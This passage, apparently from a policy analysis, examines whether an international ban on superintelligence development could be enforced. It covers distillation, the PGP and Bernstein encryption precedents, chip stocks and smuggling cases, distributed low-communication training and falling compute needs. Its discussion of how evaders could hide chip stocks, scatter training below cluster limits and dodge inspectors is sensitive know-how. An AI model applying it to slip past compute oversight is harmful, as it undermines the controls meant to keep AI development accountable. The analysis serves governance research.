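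The American response has been mostly technical so far. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic introduced new safeguards against distillation in October. At that point the US government had not responded to distillation by putting any Chinese company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, wants Congress to pass the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and also favours sanctions, arguing that they would give American developers more time to make their models safe.

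Distillation threatens a ban less than it threatens an export control. According to Reuters, it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too much come to depend on breakthroughs by more advanced providers. A ban would stop those breakthroughs among developers who obeyed it, so after a while there would be little new to distil. However, answers already collected from models would stay useful, and so would older models still on sale.

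An evader would gain more by stealing the weights of the best closed model than by distilling it. If estimates of the lag are right, the stolen model would be two to nine months ahead of the best open-weight model. An evader working alone under a ban could take much longer than that to make the same progress, so closed developers would need to guard their old weights for as long as the ban lasted.

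### The fight over exporting encryption

The closest precedent for restricting code is the American attempt to control encryption. In the early 1990s US law classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away in 1991. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. In the meantime MIT Press had printed the program's human-readable source code as a book, because the government did not restrict print in the same way. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition and turned it back into working software.

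The controls had more effect on mainstream products. In the second half of the 1990s, American companies sold many foreign customers web browsers with deliberately short encryption keys. The keys were so short that a French researcher broke one in eight days in 1995. A determined person outside the United States could get strong encryption without much trouble, but many ordinary users went without it until the government relaxed the rules in January 2000.

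Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence. He challenged the controls in court in 1995, in *Bernstein v. United States*. A federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that they made people get permission before publishing. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein could publish, but the case set no binding precedent because the government gave way before a higher court had settled the question, as it had in the 1979 case over nuclear secrets.

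Later rulings leave Congress some room to restrict publication. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001 a third upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. The judges accepted that the program was speech and allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did when run, not the ideas it expressed. A government could defend a ban on publishing dangerous weights in the same way. It might even have an easier case than with source code, since no person writes the weights and hardly anyone can learn anything by reading them. Prohibiting research papers, as the MIRI draft would, comes much closer to what the judges objected to in Bernstein's case.

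Export controls on weights have some precedent. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it. Extending such a rule to published weights would raise the First Amendment question directly.

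The objection may also apply to training. In 2023, after thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that a company with lawfully acquired data has a good but untested claim to a constitutional right to train a large model on it, and predicted that a moratorium would be challenged in court immediately. The claim looks weaker than Bernstein's, because a compute threshold limits how much computing power people may use, not what they may publish or discuss. A judge could still suspend the American bill for months while the courts considered it.

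Chinese law offers no comparable protection for publishing code. Under a joint ban, China could therefore suppress papers and model weights that the United States might have to tolerate, but people in China could read American papers as easily as Chinese ones.

The comparison with PGP fails because the two programs need very different hardware. PGP ran on any home computer, so anyone with a copy could use all of it, and stopping them would have meant taking away their computers. A copy of K3.1 Pro is useless without a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and training a better model takes far more chips than one such server contains. A government can therefore still try to control the hardware, even if it cannot stop the files from spreading.

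Small models spread as PGP did. Tencent has a translation model that can be compressed to 440 megabytes and runs on a phone without internet, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. If someone made a dangerous system that small, the PGP precedent would fit very well, and a ban would be very hard to enforce.

### From copied code to a failed ban

Critics are right that nobody can recall published code. But this defeats a ban only if the copied software is already what the ban was meant to prevent, or if an evader could use it to build that with little else. A ban on developing superintelligence would be pointless if somebody had already published the weights of one, but nobody has. The weights that have been published set a minimum level of capability that will remain available under any ban.

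People can also get more out of an old model without training it further. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 unaided and 63.9 once it could search the web and run code, according to OhmyNews. Better tools could raise the minimum level of AI capability during a ban even if nobody trained anything. Old models can also write code and practice tasks for a new one, so they are more useful to an evader than a stolen blueprint would be.

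But somebody still has to train the next model, and only a few companies publish weights close to the frontier. Most are Chinese, although Mistral published its Large 4 at about the same time as Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. These companies can change their release policies. In August 2026 Alibaba said it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for its top series. Three months later it offered a preview of the successor, Qwen4-Max, only by subscription and announced no plans to publish the weights. A ban that bound a dozen such companies would cut off most of the supply of new open-weight models.

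The evader would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, by a writer who had talked with Moonshot's researchers, concludes that their shortage of computing power must have shaped how they work, but that outsiders can hardly tell how without proprietary information. Outsiders face this difficulty even though Moonshot publishes more than most companies. A state could recruit some experienced engineers, but hiring people takes longer than copying files and is harder to hide.

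The small lag of Chinese models is limited evidence that a determined developer can manage without many chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Some of this progress is original work. Moonshot claims that its improvements to K3's design and training raised computing efficiency by 250 percent. But these companies have also been following leaders who kept moving, sold access to their models and showed which approaches worked. An evader trying to go beyond the frontier during a ban would have nobody to follow and would have to learn from its own failed experiments.

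The evidence on copying is therefore a stronger argument against waiting than against a ban. A ban that had begun in December 2026 would have left everyone with K3.1 Pro, while one that begins a year later will leave them with a better model that no later law can take away.

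## The chips already sold

Nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file, but manufacturers have already sold millions of chips, and a ban on future sales would leave those chips with their current owners.

### How many chips exist and who owns them

Epoch AI adds up sales of AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using financial reports and analysts' estimates. In January 2026 it put the world's total at more than 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Running them all took over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) later put Google's share at around 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world's supply, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. The total must be higher by December 2026, because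 chip production has continued.

These figures measure only computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the conversion compares a chip's theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second with the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Two collections of chips with the same H100e can therefore differ a lot in memory and connection speed, both of which matter for training.

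Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, the equivalent of about a million H100 chips, not counting smuggled chips or those they rent abroad. Everyone else, including xAI and the smaller cloud companies, held roughly 24 percent, the equivalent of nearly 5 million H100s.

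Even the leading developers rent most of their chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips and Anthropic more than a million, nearly all of which belonged to cloud companies. This makes a ban easier to enforce, because a developer that rents loses access to the chips as soon as their owner obeys the law.

Ownership is only a rough guide to how many chips sit in large data centres, since a big company can spread its chips over many sites. But some sites are very large. Amazon's campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and another Amazon site in Mississippi held about 200,000. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed some 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Governments would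 have little trouble finding sites like these. The few million H100e that belong to smaller owners would be harder to count, as would any chips that large owners don't declare.

### How long a chip stays useful

Recent generations of chips have stayed in use for training frontier models for about four years on average, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the American think tank IFP. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 from 2022. IFP expects future generations to spend less time at the frontier because Nvidia now releases a new one roughly every year.

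Chips still work after four years, but their owners replace them because newer ones do the same work with less electricity and space. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by 34 percent a year, or about threefold over four years. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for server power, assumes electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and excludes cooling.

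| Nvidia chip | Server power per chip | Speed in H100e | Power per H100e | Electricity per H100e for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 W | 0.32 | 2,580 W | $2,260 |
| H100 | 1,275 W | 1 | 1,275 W | $1,120 |
| GB200 | 1,833 W | 2.53 | 725 W | $635 |

An A100 uses more than three times as much electricity as a GB200 for the same amount of calculation. This gives a cloud company good reason to replace its A100s, but matters little to an evader who cannot buy a GB200. A year's electricity for an H100 costs less than 4 percent of the chip's 2025 price. If a ban also stopped the production of new AI chips, the old ones would stay close to the best available for as long as they lasted.

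Breakdowns would limit how long the chips already sold could be used. Meta blamed the graphics chips for nearly 60 percent of the interruptions in its largest Llama 3 run, or about 250 faults among 16,000 chips in 54 days. At that rate, if every fault destroyed a chip, about 10 percent of the chips would be lost in a year and half in six and a half years. The real rate of permanent failure is probably lower, since engineers can clear many faults by restarting a machine or replacing a part. Someone evading the ban without a supplier would have to take parts from other machines, so a hidden stock would shrink slowly. Regulators could therefore rely on today's chips wearing out during a ban that lasted decades, but not during one that lasted five years.

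### Consumer graphics cards

The figures so far cover chips made for data centres. Gamers also own tens of millions of graphics cards, some of which are fast enough for AI work. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card from 2022, performs between a sixth and a third as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, depending on how precisely it adds up the results.

These cards are much worse for training large models than their speed suggests. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, so a large model has to be divided among more cards. It also lacks the direct link that connects H100s in the same server, so data moving between cards has to go through the computer's ordinary expansion slots at less than a tenth of the speed.

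The MIRI draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100e outside a monitored site, which is equivalent to roughly 50 to 100 of these cards, more than any gamer owns. Someone could match a cluster of 1,000 H100s with several thousand cards, but they would need a building with at least a megawatt of power, much as they would for data-centre chips. Consumer cards therefore matter mainly for running models or training small ones, unless methods improve so much that a dangerous model needs very little hardware.

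### What a stock of chips could train

The number of chips matters because it determines how long a training run takes. The calculation for the MIRI draft's thresholds assumed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each H100. A less optimistic figure is 4 × 10¹⁴, which is about 40 percent of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The time a run takes is then

training compute ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

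By this calculation, 16 chips would take about 1.6 billion seconds, or 50 years, to reach the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The table also includes a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025.

| H100s in one place | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 4 years |
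| 100,000 | 3 days | 145 days |
| 660,000 | 11 hours | 22 days |

These times are for chips that run without interruption and are all connected by fast links. They also leave out the many smaller experiments that developers run before a large one. In practice, an evader would need considerably longer, especially if it were trying something new.

A company with a thousand H100s could cross the American threshold within a year but would need decades to match the largest runs of 2025, which did not produce superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so the table shows which evaders could repeat what leading companies have already done, but not which could go beyond it.

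### Smuggling into China

The last row of the table is the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) of how many H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world's stock, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

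Epoch AI estimated the same quantity from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it listed a dozen alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, involving about 282,000 H100e in total. It lowered this number to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, arriving at a median of 530,000.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. It assumed that between 38 and 150 dealers were active in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, and that each usually sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypassed the dealers, which brought the median to 700,000. The published estimate combines the two results, with more weight on the export side because indictments give specific quantities.

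The agreement between the results is less reassuring than it looks, because both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips, with a median of about 25 percent. (A note to the same analysis gives the range as 10 to 60 percent.) It based this estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the same known cases, a detection rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent.

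Investigators can also detect a shipment without recovering the chips. When they catch a repeat offender, they learn about earlier shipments, which have usually arrived by then. Under a ban, that kind of detection would help governments estimate the size of a hidden stock but would not reduce it.

Other researchers have reached similar totals. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. Zakaria started from the 2024 estimate, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from that same estimate, so these are not independent checks.

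Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the chips on Epoch AI's list. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server manufacturer Supermicro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Epoch AI counts these as about 141,000 H100e, although the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth arrived. In October a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment accuses Sun of helping to deceive a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers that were already in China.

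Liaw pleaded not guilty and the third defendant is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Supermicro is not a defendant and has dismissed or cut ties with all three. The investigation has spread to Asia. Taiwan has indicted nine more people over smuggled Nvidia chips, and Singapore said in November that it was looking into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

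The case against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is weaker. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e. They may be in China or elsewhere, and Epoch AI allowed that none of them may have been smuggled. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged the company, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

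The US government was slow to act on its suspicions. Its inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is not a finding that diversion took place. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that other departments had pressed for the listing and that President Trump defended the commerce secretary as careful not to upset China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the listing covers chips made in Taiwan. Officials reject his reading, and Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever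 they are made.

Much smaller operations can still matter to a ban. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a shell company near Houston, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors called it the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from this case that probably reached China. Working together without interruption, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over five months.

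### Why a ban would be harder to evade than an export control

Smuggling on this scale is the critics' best evidence on hardware, but only the seller's side was trying to enforce the law. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so smugglers had to deceive officials only until the chips arrived, and dealers could then advertise them. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Buyers could install the chips in ordinary data centres, hire technicians to maintain them and rent them to customers.

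If China joined a ban and enforced it, each of those activities would become risky. Dealers would have to find customers without advertising, and a data centre would have to explain its chips to Chinese inspectors. The police could follow a chip from a dealer to its owner, which American investigators cannot do in China. Countries along the route can also help. Malaysia said in November that it would tell its data centres not to host or serve the seven companies on the new American list, including a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed.

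All of this would hinder private evaders in China much more than the Chinese government, if the government itself broke the agreement. It could order its inspectors to ignore violations. It would also have little need for smugglers, because Chinese companies already own about a million H100e legally, more than the central estimate of what has been smuggled in. The state would only have to leave some of them out of its declarations. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main supplier of AI compute in China, at least on paper, and its chips don't pass through American customs. IFP expected China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1 to 2 percent of America's, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

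The chip sales that governments allow before a ban also affect how many chips they have to find afterwards. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the main chip involved. If all of them had arrived, China's AI compute would have grown by about two-fifths.

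### What China could divert before a deal

In Plan A, its proposal for a joint slowdown, the AI Futures Project imagines that China secretly starts gathering chips a year before signing a deal with the United States. The project estimates with 80 percent confidence that a competent effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

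The world in Plan A has about 200 million H100e by the start of 2029, so these percentages amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e. The same percentages of the stock at the end of 2025 would be only 20,000 to 280,000. This is another argument for starting a ban early, since the same percentage of a larger stock can train a much larger model.

Plan A's range also assumes that the United States enforces the plan's policies competently. The 3 percent that smugglers are thought to have moved by 2025 is more than twice the upper end of the range. The comparison is imperfect, because the smuggling lasted more than a year and supplied many competing buyers, whereas the diverted chips would all go to one project. But the history of the Megaspeed inquiry suggests that competent enforcement can't be taken for granted.

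In one branch of Plan A, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, while lawful developers devote around 100 million to research. The AI Futures Project expects the covert project to progress very slowly with so much less hardware. It therefore wants lawful computing capacity to keep growing during the slowdown, because methods spread to covert projects but chips do not. This is a good reason to expect lawful developers to stay ahead under Plan A. Under a complete ban there would be no lawful developers, so the outcome would depend on whether the covert project could build superintelligence with 500,000 H100e before somebody found the chips.

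### Training on scattered chips

Chips in different places are much less useful than the same number in one building. In the usual method of training on many chips, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different data. After every step, which might take ten seconds, the groups average the changes they have computed for the weights to keep the copies identical. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, every group has to send 200 gigabytes. Inside a data centre, many fast links working in parallel can send this in seconds. A one-gigabit internet connection would take about 27 minutes, so the chips would spend more than 99 percent of their time waiting.

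Chips in different places can train a single model together. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model in several data centres at once in 2023, using its own very fast network. A private group with ordinary internet connections has to send less data between its chips.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method for training one model across several sites that rarely communicate. Each site starts with the same weights, trains alone for several hundred steps, and calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the shared weights, and repeat the process. In the original experiments, eight groups of chips that communicated once every 500 steps trained small language models about as well as the usual method did, with 500 times less communication.

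In the example of the 100-billion-weight model, 500 steps take 83 minutes and the exchange takes 27, so the chips would be busy about three-quarters of the time. Streaming DiLoCo, a successor from January 2025, reduces the wait further. Sites keep training while they send the model in pieces, and they use four bits for each number instead of 16, which would cut the exchange from 27 minutes to seven.

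Actual training runs over the internet have been far smaller than those in data centres. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, finished a model with 10 billion weights in November 2024, using up to 112 H100s on three continents and about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In May 2025 Nous Research, another start-up, began training a model with 40 billion weights. The full planned run, on 20 trillion tokens, would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One of the largest runs of 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That run took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the largest data-centre runs of 2025 and a twentieth of the American bill's threshold.

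About 20 participants at a time worked on Covenant-72B, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so each participant would have exceeded the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored site. Smaller sites can run short of memory. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes for each weight, to hold the weight and the records used to adjust it. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, more than 16 H100s have. Engineers can save memory or divide one copy of the model among several sites, but dividing it again requires fast connections between them. Adding more sites also makes each one's work somewhat less useful, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges.

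Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on automatically checked practice tasks, is easier to spread across many sites. Much of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts at the tasks, which each site can do with a copy of the weights and little contact with the others. In May 2025, Prime Intellect took this approach to improve an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, using chips contributed from around the world. If developers keep shifting effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning, scattered chips will become more useful, especially to an evader who starts from a downloaded model.

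### Private stocks and state stocks

A private group that wanted to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, using sites with 16 H100s each, would need about 50 sites and 800 chips, even if spreading the chips out did not reduce efficiency. A determined company could manage that, although the MIRI draft's rule on connected chips would still forbid it. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the group would need 40,000 chips at about 2,500 sites. It would have to buy more than a billion dollars' worth of hardware on a black market and keep all the sites supplied and staffed, for a run that leading companies could already do in 2025.

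A government that wanted to evade the ban could put 100,000 of its chips in a few protected buildings with fast links and finish the same run in about five months. It would not have to scatter the chips or hide them from its own police.

Small private stocks are therefore a different problem from state-sized ones. There are too many small owners for inspectors to find them all, but missing most of them does little harm as long as they cannot combine their chips and dangerous models need far more hardware than any one of them has. Ordinary policing, limits on cluster size and pressure on suppliers can keep private stocks small, but they would not stop a state. Missing one covert government project with 500,000 H100e could matter more than missing every unregistered cluster of a few dozen chips.

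## How falling compute needs weaken a ban over time

A private owner's sixteen chips are harmless only while building a dangerous model takes far more compute than they can supply. This margin shrinks every year because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data.

Suppose that a given capability takes C₀ FLOP of training today and that the requirement falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it takes

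C₀ ÷ gᵗ.

If g is 3, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 4 × 10²² in five years. By then, a legal threshold still set at 10²⁵ would let through far more capable models than its drafters intended. The yearly adjustment in the American bill allows for this, but nobody knows g with much precision.

### How researchers estimate the rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known estimate. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, using scores for how well each model predicted the next word in standard texts. They started from a formula in which a model's error falls as its number of weights N and its amount of training data D rise:

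error = A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ,

where A, B, α and β are constants. They then assumed that better methods work like extra weights and extra data, in amounts that grow by a steady percentage each year, and found the percentages that best fitted the results. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates combine. If better methods doubled the effective number of weights every 16 months and the effective data every 16 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

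*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g, the factor by which compute needs fall each year, roughly 3. The estimate covers only pre-training and ends before developers began training models to reason at length. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval for g to between 1.5 and 64, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's review of the published estimates.

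The same review lists a second study led by Ho, from 2025. Its main method put g at about 6, with intervals running from 2 to 50 across families of models. Two other methods gave 10 and 20, so the choice of statistical method alone can change the estimate threefold.

The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty. For each of twelve capability levels on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher picked out the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them on a graph of compute against release date. The slope of the line gives g for that level. The median of the twelve values was 16. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was 57, which he rounded to 60.

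Some of these lines rest on very few models. At one level g was about 2, and at another it was 30,000. Epoch AI illustrates how this can happen with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, used about a fifth of the compute and performed about as well. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that compute needs fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The critic argued that their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any successor would look efficient by comparison. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic conceded the point.

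Two other objections are stronger. Tuning to public tests has become more common, and it makes small recent models look more capable than they are. Models that reason at length also use a larger share of their compute when answering, so their training compute understates the total compute needed to get the same result. Scher's guess for the following year was 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. The critic's forecast implied about 13.

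Estimates of how fast methods improve also depend on the test used. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because early models could reach it with a little more compute, while a hard target makes them look very important, because early models might have needed almost unlimited compute. The statistical studies wrongly assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

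Even so, g is probably well above 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this is a gain of two to five times a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025, and a study of falling prices arrived at about 3, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. When Epoch AI also counts improvements in post-training, its best guess is 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

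### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's figures measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an already reached capability falls. Frontier progress is how far improved methods raise the highest capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because researchers would need to know, for example, how well a developer in 2012 would have done with that year's methods and today's compute.

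Catching up is probably easier, because developers can follow the leader's approach and distil its models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took 3 percent as much compute to train. Such figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI points out that distillation also does not help a developer surpass the best existing teacher.

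Under a ban, the catch-up rates apply to capabilities that already existed when the ban began. Someone evading the ban to build superintelligence would depend instead on progress at the frontier.

### When sixteen chips would be enough

Sixteen H100s running for a year, at the less optimistic speed assumed earlier, supply about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, or 2,500 times as much. If reaching the same capability takes that much today, the sixteen chips will be able to do it in a year's training once the requirement has fallen 2,500-fold. The wait in years is

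t = ln(2,500) ÷ ln(g).

The table shows how long an evader would have to wait before starting training on this cluster and on two larger ones. In each case, the training would then take another year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to halve | Wait with 16 H100s | Wait with 1,000 H100s | Wait with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 7.1 years | 3.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 4.4 years | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
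| 16× | 3 months | 2.8 years | 1.3 years | 0.5 years |
| 60× | 2 months | 1.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.3 years |

At Epoch AI's best guess of 10×, the wait with 16 chips would be 3.4 years. The more optimistic assumptions behind the MIRI draft would shorten the waits for 16 chips by three to ten months. Limited memory could lengthen them, since the capability would have to fit into a model of about 80 billion weights.

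These waits are for a capability that exists today, not for superintelligence. Present methods may be unable to produce superintelligence, but if it took a thousand times as much compute as the largest runs of 2025, the wait with sixteen chips would be 6.3 years longer at 3× a year. At 60× a year it would be only 1.7 years longer, but that figure means little because 60× is a rate for catching up with models that already exist.

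The example also matters less than it seems for anyone content with existing capabilities, since they can already download a model only months behind the best. Falling compute needs would let a small group train its own models at that level, and so test ideas for going further.

A fixed limit on hardware weakens as fast as compute needs fall. If needs fall 3× a year, governments would have to cut the MIRI draft's limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about a fifth of one H100 after four years to keep the same margin of safety. That is roughly the speed of a single high-end gaming card. At 16× a year, they would have to make that cut after about a year and a half. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. This is their main reason for wanting to slow the research itself.

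### Whether progress would slow under a ban

All these waits are based on compute needs continuing to fall as they have in the past, but a ban would remove much of what has made them fall.

Research on AI methods uses a lot of compute because developers have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. A good idea can also fail in a small model. Training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, though the same technique became very valuable in larger models. An evader with a few chips could therefore struggle to tell good ideas from bad ones. Commenters on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argue that most past discoveries would not have happened if computing had stayed expensive, although one of them still expects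 hardware limits to fail in the long run.

Many researchers would also leave the field. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on their book's companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares write that most people don't want to break the law, so outlawing certain experiments and publications would dissuade almost all potential researchers. They accept that some would carry on, but without funding or law-abiding colleagues. Much of the spending on data would stop as well. Leading developers pay billions of dollars for training data and practice tasks, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Few suppliers would sell to a covert project if they risked prison.

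If g fell from 3 to 1.5, the wait with sixteen chips would grow from 7 years to 19, and at 1.2 it would be 43 years. A single breakthrough would then shorten the wait by more. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would save less than two years if g were 3, but nearly five if g were 1.5. Even if a ban slowed everyday research, a lucky discovery could therefore still shorten the wait considerably, and inspectors might have little warning of it.

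### Whether small evaders would benefit

Some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If most did, evaders limited to small runs would gain little from them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without well-known improvements and comparing how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested cut compute needs by less than a factor of 10. They estimated from other studies that the remaining ones cut them by less than another factor of 10. The total reduction for small models is therefore less than 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023.

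To explain the difference, they trained transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. When they extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the total saving from all methods was about 3,360-fold. Most of it came from switching to transformers and from dividing compute better between model size and data.

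On this evidence, progress can appear rapid simply because developers keep training larger models. Even if nobody invents anything, the newest design in the study becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs as models grow, but no more efficient relative to an ordinary transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in algorithms.

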